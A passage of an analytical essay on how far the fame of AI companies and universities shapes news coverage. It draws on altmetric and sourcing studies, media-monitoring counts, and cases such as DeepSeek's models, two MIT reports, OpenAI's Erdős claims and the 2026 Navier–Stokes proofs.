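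The experiments are harder to reconcile with the large imbalance in news coverage. Names might have most of their effect when someone decides what to read. Neither survey included such a decision, and the effects were modest in the two experiments on reviewers, which did. Top universities and companies raised the odds of a bid at WSDM by 13% to 17%, and Smith's name raised the odds that a researcher would accept the invitation by about 40%. News coverage is so rare that odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so an effect as large as Smith's would make a paper about 1.4 times as likely to get covered, compared with the actual ratio of 2.75 for the top 50 universities.

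If reporters respond to names about as much as reviewers do, most of that imbalance must have other causes, such as more important research, better journals and busier press offices. But reporters could respond more strongly, because they know less about the subject and have far more papers to choose from.

None of these experiments tested news about AI. At WSDM, a company's name had the largest effect of the three, even among experts who had read the papers, which gives some reason to expect a larger effect in AI news. An AI company's announcement also may not contain anything as easy to check as a sample size. Experimenters could test this directly and fairly simply by sending AI reporters the same summary of a result, under OpenAI's name for some and an unknown company's for others, and counting how many want to know more. They would need OpenAI's permission, or would have to tell the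 reporters that the announcement was invented, which would make the test less realistic.

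## How far AI news follows the companies

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI reporters, so most of the evidence about AI news comes from counts of online mentions of companies' papers, people quoted in newspapers, and articles about each company. These counts can show how much attention companies get, but not whether they get it because of their names, their work or their press offices.

People who complain that AI news follows the companies often make two claims at once. The first is that companies set the topics, so reporters write about AI when a company launches a model or raises money. The second is that articles repeat a company's opinion of its own product. The first can be true without the second, as when a newspaper puts a launch on its front page but calls the model a disappointment.

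### Attention to company papers

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared the online attention that AI papers from 2012 to 2021 received, using the Altmetric Attention Score, which gives a news story more weight than a blog post or a tweet. Papers written entirely by company researchers averaged 28.6, while university papers averaged 12.0 and papers that the two groups wrote together averaged 12.9.

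Most of that gap comes from a single paper. The sample had only 294 company papers, compared with 12,639 from universities, and the top company paper scored 3,051. Without it, the company average falls to about 18, and the gap with universities shrinks from nearly 17 points to about six. The median score was 3 in all three groups, so a typical company paper got no more attention than a typical university paper.

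Färber and Tampakis also compared the papers by rank, which keeps one huge score from dominating the result. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the three groups differed, then Mann–Whitney tests to compare them in pairs. Company papers and joint papers both ranked significantly higher than university papers, but did not differ significantly from each other. The differences were small. On a scale from 1 to 6 that gives extra weight to the most-mentioned papers, company papers scored 2.10, joint papers 2.14 and university papers 1.91.

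These comparisons leave out papers that nobody mentioned online. Judging by the totals that Färber and Tampakis give, roughly 20% of company papers and 18% of university papers had an entry in the Altmetric database. Having a company's name on a paper therefore seems to have made little difference to whether it was mentioned at all. The companies' advantage came mainly from a small number of papers that got a lot of attention.

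Company papers may have deserved the extra attention. On average, they received almost five times as many citations as university papers, a larger advantage than they had in online attention. About 11% of company papers were in the top fifth for both citations and attention, compared with 6% of university papers. If company names drew attention to unimportant work, we would also expect more company papers to have a lot of attention and hardly any citations. Such papers were about equally rare in both groups, at 2% for companies and 3% for universities. But the company figure represents only about six of 294 papers, and a company's fame can also increase its citations.

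Färber and Tampakis suggest that companies have more impact because they hire leading researchers, own more computing power and hold data that universities can't get. Publicity may be another cause, at least of the online attention.

Research on social media shows a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Those papers had about twice as much impact on average, and the advantage extended to the news, social media and policy documents.

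The companies' names probably can't explain all of this, because only 20% of the papers revealed a link to a company anywhere in the text. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention access to the platforms' data, publicity campaigns and the characteristics of the researchers as possible causes, but leave the question open. The researchers' standing may well matter, since authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had ties to a company. A past grant from Meta is a much looser connection than a job there, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens when OpenAI or Google publishes its own paper.

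### Whom reporters quote

Much of the case that companies lead AI news comes from a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. As mentioned earlier, nearly 60% of the articles centered on industry news. The products covered ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Sources from industry outnumbered those from government six to one and those from academia nearly two to one. Most industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

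Reporters also rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a given problem. Companies therefore seem to have supplied many of the judgments in British AI coverage in 2018, as well as the topics.

The following year, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* looked at which academics get into the news. It covered the 150 most-cited AI researchers with academic email addresses in each of Britain and the United States, and counted their mentions in 114 news outlets up to September 2019. The 16% who also had a company affiliation got 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations.

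That is about nine times as many mentions per person as the other researchers got. The ratio was higher in a statistical model that adjusted for citations, field, career length and gender, at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States. Both estimates are very uncertain because a few people received most of the mentions.

Ten researchers in each country got at least 70% of that country's mentions, while more than half of the researchers got none. This is far more lopsided than science news generally, where the top 50 universities get about twice their share of coverage. The researchers mentioned most were mostly not the most cited in the field, and the ten most-cited researchers received 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

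Among all 300 researchers, citations had no significant relation to news mentions. This may be only weak evidence against the view that reputation is a fair guide to importance, because everyone in the sample was already among the most-cited researchers in their country, and citation differences within that group may have little to do with who is worth quoting.

It is also hard to tell whether the company affiliation or the fame came first. Technology companies had been hiring prominent academics, so some of these people may have been in the news before they had any connection to a company. Reporters' habits then help keep the same people in the news, a small-scale form of cumulative advantage. One British journalist said that when you find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Others admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles, so a researcher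 who appears once may soon appear several times.

Both of these studies describe the years before ChatGPT, when AI was a much smaller subject. By the early 2020s, companies' lead over scientists had probably narrowed. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker examined 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They recorded who put forward each frame, meaning an interpretation of what a story is about, such as AI as a help in everyday life or a threat to jobs. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the frames, people from business 13.4% and scientists 11.5%.

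Zai and colleagues also tried an automated method that counted the people and organizations named in articles. By this count, politicians became the largest group, at 33%, although human coders had found that they supplied only 3% of the frames. Journalists fell to 15%. Many of the people an article names don't put forward a view in it, which is a reason for caution about any count of how often the news mentions OpenAI or Elon Musk.

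### Whose opinion the articles follow

If journalists supply most of the frames, the judgments in AI news may be largely their own, but reporters can also restate a company's opinion in their own words. Most of the positions that Zai and colleagues found were favorable to AI. Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors, whom Nielsen cites, reviewed 30 studies and also found mostly positive coverage with an emphasis on economics. Favorable coverage doesn't prove that reporters copied the companies, because some of the products worked.

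Comparing articles that quote different people is more informative. Vicsek and colleagues did this with 208 articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They noted whether each article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who were developing a product themselves.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly positive | Mainly negative |
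|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The tone differs greatly between the top and bottom rows, but the quotations may not have caused all of the difference. A reporter investigating a harmful product will look for its critics, while a reporter writing a short item about a launch may call only the company. The same doubt applied to the comparison of health stories with and without an outside expert. Tone also varied by newspaper. The Wall Street Journal published nearly half of the articles, and 58% of its articles were mainly positive, compared with 29% of the Washington Post's.

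The table suggests that companies had more influence over what reporters covered than over whether reporters agreed with them. The views of people with a stake in the product appeared in 167 of the 208 articles (80%), but only 54% of those 167 were mainly positive. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, mostly on existing AI products.

A fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake were still mainly negative, because the journalists added criticism of their own. The share was 38% at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

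Extravagant claims about AI were rare. They usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, and over half of the articles mentioned its technical shortcomings. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

All of these articles were published before ChatGPT, when interest in AI was at a low point between two peaks. Reporters may find it easier to be skeptical when a technology seems to have stalled. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil over a longer period, June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the first ten months of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too found the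 coverage more critical than the usual complaints about hype suggest.

But Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers treated the spread of AI as unavoidable, even when they left open where it would lead. Magalhães thinks journalists served Big Tech's interests by doing this. He would have liked them to give more space to people who have long called for "radical resistance" to the way companies are introducing AI.

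He objects to an assumption, which is neither a topic nor quite a judgment. An article can harshly criticize a company's chatbot and still assume that everyone will soon have to use one. A coder who records only the tone will classify the article as critical, though the company might be happy with it. Criti-hype works in much the same way. But the reporters may have thought AI would spread because they could see it spreading, not because a company told them so.

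Research on later coverage agrees with these two studies. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established American news media, concludes that their coverage had moved beyond early optimism to a more nuanced discussion, which included fears about disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental costs. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. But these are the largest and best-staffed newspapers. A local paper or a website with two technology reporters probably relies more on what companies send it.

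### Coverage of each company in 2025 and 2026

The most recent counts come from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises companies on their communications. It examined 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets around the world in 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). ChatGPT appeared in 36% of all the articles.

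In 2025, 57% of the coverage was positive, and optimism peaked around model launches, major conferences and announcements of large investments. Companies plan most of these events, so they had considerable influence over when AI was in the news, and apparently over the tone of the coverage at those times.

In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) repeated the analysis for CARMA with 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. Positive coverage had fallen to 47%, while negative coverage had risen from 13% to 28%. The number of countries also rose from 37 to 45, which may explain some of the change. Executives remained as prominent as before. Chief executives and other senior executives, not all from AI companies, made up 55% of the commentators, compared with 14% for academics.

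Executives can supply a topic but lose control of how the press judges it, as in stories about layoffs. About 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI in early 2026 concerned job cuts. Many of the executives talked about retraining and said that AI would help their employees, but 52% of these articles were negative and only 18% were positive.

Anthropic's share of coverage changed the most, rising from 4% to 17%. Sanchis attributes this to the company's clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. If that is right, none of the three views about attention explains the rise very well. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2025, so neither its prestige nor the quality of its work is likely to have quadrupled within months. It had also promoted itself as the safety-conscious company for years without getting much coverage for it. A fight with the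 government is news in itself and belongs in the term for everything else in the simple model of attention. An unknown company in the same fight would probably have received less coverage, but CARMA's figures can't show how much less.

For individuals, being well known seems to attract more coverage than scientific prestige does. Among the ten AI executives that Sanchis lists, Elon Musk received 30% of the coverage and OpenAI's Sam Altman 28%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel prize in 2024, received 3%.

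It is harder to say whether companies get the coverage their models deserve. Virtual Uncle (2026), a blog that summarized Stanford's latest AI Index, lists the six companies that led the Arena ranking in March 2026. Arena is a website where people choose the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, so a company's name should have little effect on the result. The blog describes the gaps between the six as razor thin. The table compares each company's rank with its share of company coverage in CARMA's count.

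| Company | Place on Arena, March 2026 | Share of coverage, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 17% |
| xAI | 2 | 6% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 3 | 17% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 5 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2% |

OpenAI got about ten times as much coverage as Alibaba or DeepSeek, and more than three times as much as xAI, even though people liked the companies' models almost equally. Model quality, at least as Arena measures it, can't explain differences of that size.

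The companies at the bottom of the table do worse on other measures. Alibaba, for example, was about six months behind Google on Epoch AI's index. CARMA also counted every kind of story about a company, including lawsuits, investments and arguments between executives, and its figure for Alibaba covers only the cloud-computing business. Very large companies make news whether or not they have the best model. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia each received 9% of the coverage without being in Arena's top six.

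A company doesn't need to be famous already to get a lot of coverage. DeepSeek was little known outside China before 2025, but that year its chatbot appeared in 19% of the articles CARMA examined, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini and 4% for Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek drew attention partly because of government bans and worries about China, not only because of how good its model was.

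## Cases that separate the name from the result

Individual cases, unlike counts of news stories, sometimes keep an institution's name or the quality of its work roughly constant while something else changes. For example, two weak pieces of AI research carried MIT's name within a year of each other, one favorable to AI and the other unfavorable.

Cases like these can show that something happens, but not how often. Suppose that famous universities produce 100 flawed AI papers a year and other institutions produce 1,000, and that 5% of each group get wide coverage. The university's name then makes no difference to coverage, but anyone looking for widely covered, flawed papers from famous universities will still find five a year. Cases like these also leave out important results that nobody noticed.

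### Two DeepSeek models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024. Its technical report presented V3 as comparable to the leading American models on many benchmarks. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, it cost $5.576 million, far less than people thought the American companies were spending.

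Specialists noticed DeepSeek's V3 model at once, but few people outside the industry did. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek's chatbot rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history.

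The difference in attention doesn't seem to reflect importance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and R1 was less interesting as engineering. He was writing about a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he wasn't neutral. R1 gave other developers an open example of a reasoning model, but it's hard to argue that V3 mattered so much less that it deserved to go almost unnoticed.

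DeepSeek was little known both when it released V3 in December 2024 and when it released R1 in January 2025, so its reputation can't explain why R1 got more attention. More likely causes are the free app, the easy comparison with o1 and worries about competition with China. V3 also probably got less attention because it came out the day after Christmas. Once the stock market had fallen, newspapers could report on that even if their reporters didn't understand the model.

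So a lab can become world news without much prestige. This counts against the view that reputation alone decides which labs get coverage, but reputation may still affect how soon they get it. If OpenAI had released V3 at that price, reporters might have covered it in December, so DeepSeek's obscurity may have delayed coverage by a month.

Many news stories also distorted the cost, giving about $6 million as the price of building R1 or of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek had stated clearly in its report that the figure covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated at the end of January that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. In the health studies, exaggeration usually began in the press release. Here DeepSeek included the caveat and reporters dropped it, much as most health stories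 left out a release's statement about cause and effect.

### Weak evidence under MIT's name

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

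The Wall Street Journal published an article about the student and the findings in December. In it, two eminent MIT economists praised the work, David Autor and the recent Nobel prize winner Daron Acemoglu. But neither had collected the data, and their praise depended on the preprint describing the data accurately.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the study with Autor and Acemoglu, who passed them on to MIT. On 16 May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Citing student privacy, it did not disclose what its review had found.

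The Wall Street Journal covered this announcement too, so some readers of the original story probably saw the correction. But people went on citing the findings during the roughly four months between the first doubts and the public statement.

MIT's name may not have been the main reason the study drew attention. A randomized trial of AI in a real company, with effects that large, would have interested reporters wherever it came from. MIT's name and the two economists made the study easier to believe. In the earlier example, a reporter called one expert, who was more generous to a famous lab, while in this case the experts were at the same university as the author.

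In July 2025 the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project published a report with the opposite message. *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues, stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Fortune reported in August that, according to MIT, 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell the same week, and some market reports partly blamed the study and a remark by Sam Altman that investors were overexcited about AI.

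The report's own numbers don't support that headline. For custom and task-specific AI tools, 60% of organizations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore include many organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was

5% / 20% = 25%

A failure rate of 75% is still high, but the standard for success was strict, since users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profits. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organizations deploying them. NANDA also had an interest in the subject, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommended agents that can learn and remember as the solution.

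Critics pointed out many of these problems within days, but their criticism was harder to pass on than the 95% figure itself. Explaining what is wrong with the figure takes a paragraph of arithmetic, while MIT's statement about the preprint fits into one sentence. People who thought AI was a bubble kept citing the figure.

MIT's name evidently helped bring coverage to opposite claims about AI, first that it makes scientists much more productive and then that companies get nothing from it. Both documents also contained a startling number, which press officers look for. A larger survey by S&P Global that year found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, but it seems to have made less of an impression. It lacked MIT's name, but 42% is also less startling than 95%.

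### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which ones are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found forgotten papers in which people had already solved them, which is useful but isn't what Weil had announced. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation and explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and the heads of rival laboratories mocked OpenAI in public.

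This correction spread unusually fast because anyone could look up the papers, Bloom was the obvious authority, and OpenAI's competitors were happy to pass the news on. OpenAI's fame probably helped too, because nobody would have had a reason to gloat over a false claim by an unknown start-up.

Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had actually disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more pairs than points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, The Decoder reported that month.

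Bloom was one of the people who checked it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, argued that this mattered more than the number of mathematicians involved, because Bloom had a record of catching overstated claims about AI. That seems right, since a reporter learns very little from the approval of a checker who approves nearly everything.

Both announcements came from OpenAI, so a reporter who relied on the company's name would have treated them alike, even though checking them easily showed the difference.

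The May result also affected coverage of other people's work. Around the same time, mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI in their field. The Silicon Reckoner essay *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* describes a collection of news stories in ten languages about the declaration. Nearly every story mentioned OpenAI's result, and most of those began with it. Casual readers would probably have assumed that the declaration was a response to OpenAI, though the two were independent. The essay concedes that nobody can know how the press would have covered the declaration otherwise. The declaration might have received less coverage without a link to a famous company.

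### The race over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. With the units chosen to remove the constants, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f any outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Without it, the equations become the simpler Euler equations. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup.

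In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier-Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. A and B are that fluids without an outside force always stay smooth, while C and D are that a blowup can happen, with an outside force allowed as long as it is smooth.

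Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had spent years on blowups that use a force. They built solutions by hand from infinitely many layers, but the force was no longer smooth when they combined the layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach. Working with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, they had a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations by August 2026.

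The table sets out the two sides' accounts of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find a proof of the Euler blowup | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on the open ones |
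| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to OpenAI about the rumor | |
| 5 September | | The model's agents finish a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI and declines its proposals | Finishes the Lean check and proposes a coordinated release |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Publish the Euler result and two related ones, with a statement about OpenAI | |
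| 8 September, morning | | Announces the Navier–Stokes result |

The rumor wrongly credited Anthropic with the work, which Buckmaster described as a personal collaboration involving neither employer. It also called the result a Millennium problem, but the forced Euler problem is not one. As the story spread, people attributed the work to a more famous source and exaggerated its importance. This resembles the Matthew effect, except that Anthropic had not asked for the credit or done the work.

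The false belief that a famous rival had solved a major problem led OpenAI to solve it. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Altman acknowledged OpenAI had started after hearing that Anthropic's models had succeeded. Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too".

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers gave different groups of AI agents different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes. As a warm-up, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents succeeded 88 hours after the first agents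 had started.

Few institutions could have done this. The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the agents' 300 billion output tokens on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. About 130 billion tokens went into Navier–Stokes, or $6.5 million at the same price. That is consistent with OpenAI's estimate of "millions of dollars" and supports the view that the most famous labs get attention partly because they can do things that others can't.

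### What the newspapers covered

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work did not need a press office to reach specialists. Within about an hour of its release, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called it "a remarkable achievement" on the social network Mastodon (Tao, 2026). Buckmaster had explained the main ideas to Tao by phone, so the pair did have good connections.

The general press mostly led with OpenAI, which had briefed reporters on a call. The Straits Times, for example, ran a New York Times story under the headline *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The two announcements came 12 hours apart, and both concerned computer-checked proofs that relied on AI. But OpenAI was more famous, did more publicity, and announced a bigger result (a Millennium problem rather than forced Euler), all of which might attract attention. Reporters who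 chose purely by importance would also have led with OpenAI.

The reporters also did more than repeat the company's claims. Axios put the credit dispute in its headline. Others were cautious about the proof, including Smithsonian Magazine in *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*. Stan (2026) was the most skeptical, pointing out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had published proofs anyone could check by machine, while OpenAI had made its announcement on a press call.

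After OpenAI published its paper and Lean files, The Next Web ran another story, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. It stated that the earlier complaint was "no longer true" and that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, because it involved an outside force. A reader who saw only the first story would have been more doubtful than the evidence justified.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa probably benefited least from the coverage. Quanta reported that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the pair's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Specialists gave them much credit, but few headlines named them. Unlike the obscure scientists in Merton's interviews, they had not proved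 the final result themselves, so it's hard to say how much of the headline credit they should have received.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster raised two concerns about OpenAI. One was that it had learned of the pair's research direction and raced to finish the work before them. The other was that their unpublished drafts, which they had put into Codex, might have helped OpenAI's model. He said he didn't know whether this had happened and was not accusing anyone of it.

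Buckmaster did make allegations about the conversations on 6 September. According to Mills, he alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster also said that when he threatened to go public, he got the reply "Why would you ruin your career?" If Buckmaster's account is accurate, Alpöge nearly lost credit for his work because of his employer, which had nothing to do with that work.

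OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and it acknowledged that the pair had the forced Euler result first. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported this denial but noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

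Later work suggests that the proofs resemble each other less than that. Lei and Ren (2026) mainly explained OpenAI's proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, but they also briefly contrasted the two methods. Alpöge and Buckmaster add finer and finer layers of ripples, and the existing flow amplifies each layer. OpenAI's proof starts with a collapsing whirlpool that doesn't quite satisfy the equations. Short pulses of ripples then supply the momentum the whirlpool lacks, and repeated corrections make the remaining force smooth.

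This makes copying unlikely, at least of the main construction, but the rumor may still have influenced OpenAI. Knowing that somebody has succeeded makes an expensive search look worthwhile. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. Only OpenAI could investigate whether training on the pair's data made any difference.

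### Is the proof correct?

OpenAI's proof is correct. The Lean check covers the logic, but as Quanta explained, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have since worked through the whole argument and written a two-part explanation, for which they claimed no original contribution. Their later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (27 November 2026), gives a shorter proof of the same result.

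In their version the fluid starts at rest and blows up at time 1. Shortly before that, its greatest speed is at least

c·(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower bound grows slightly more than tenfold.

The main reservation about OpenAI's result concerned its importance. Scientific American later explained that most experts write the problem without the outside force because they had assumed it made no difference. A blowup that needs the force might therefore seem like a technicality. Lei and Ren's paper weakens this objection by showing that the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

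By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force, which they released on 20 November. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) records their statement that Claude had proved it under their guidance. This is the stronger result because it settles version C, since a force of zero is smooth, and also shows that version A is false.

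Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected outlets to report these results widely. Comparing that coverage with the coverage of OpenAI's proof would be useful, since the less famous team now had the more important theorem. The comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, because OpenAI had been first and a second solution to a famous problem usually gets less coverage.

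Nobody has won the prize yet. The Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in an approved publication and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI said in September that it did not intend to claim the money.

Gebru and Bender doubted the novelty of the summer's AI mathematics, and both teams did owe a lot to earlier work. Mathematicians judged the result more favorably. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it "a milestone in the history of mathematics". It also noted that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together, which headlines crediting "AI" tend to leave out.

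### The Fields medalists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that the goal of mathematics is human understanding as well as solved problems, and that companies racing to solve famous problems endanger the culture that produces this understanding. They also raised concerns about attribution, plagiarism and rushed announcements.

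Tao was among them. A few months earlier he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, Howlett reported in Scientific American (*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Tao now called it "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were pursuing powerful AI regardless of its value to society. His reputation had helped to promote AI mathematics before it helped to publicize the case against the companies.

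The medalists' names mattered to the coverage. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration, but Howlett's headline was about the 25 with medals. This is some evidence that prestige can attract attention to criticism of AI companies as well as to their products. But the declaration came at the end of a week when AI mathematics was already front-page news, so reporters might have covered it even if its signatories had been less distinguished.

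Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the paper's objections in a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), and he expects them to look weaker over time. He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that machine-checked proofs would give them more results to use. He accepted that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a difficult problem. If AI makes some celebrated problems easy, he would count that as a discovery about the problems. Nguyen works for one of the companies competing to develop AI, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

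M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medalists about understanding but was dissatisfied with the declaration. He wrote that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals, and that complaining about the difference looked naive. He also thought the medalists had missed a chance to change their own field. Universities count papers and citations when they hire, and journals compete for results. Doğan argued that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it well.

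## Effects on what people believe about AI risk

People can notice a warning without believing it, or believe it without trusting the person who gave it, so a famous employer may affect attention and belief differently. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it, and their jobs give readers reason both to take them seriously and to be suspicious.

It is hard to tell whether such warnings make people's beliefs more accurate, because nobody knows the true chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some researchers gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A change in public opinion could therefore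 bring people closer to some experts and further from others.

### Are the warnings advertising?

The term criti-hype comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. He explained it in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses. The term describes criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and treats them as threats. Such criticism, he wrote, "feeds and nourishes on the hype".

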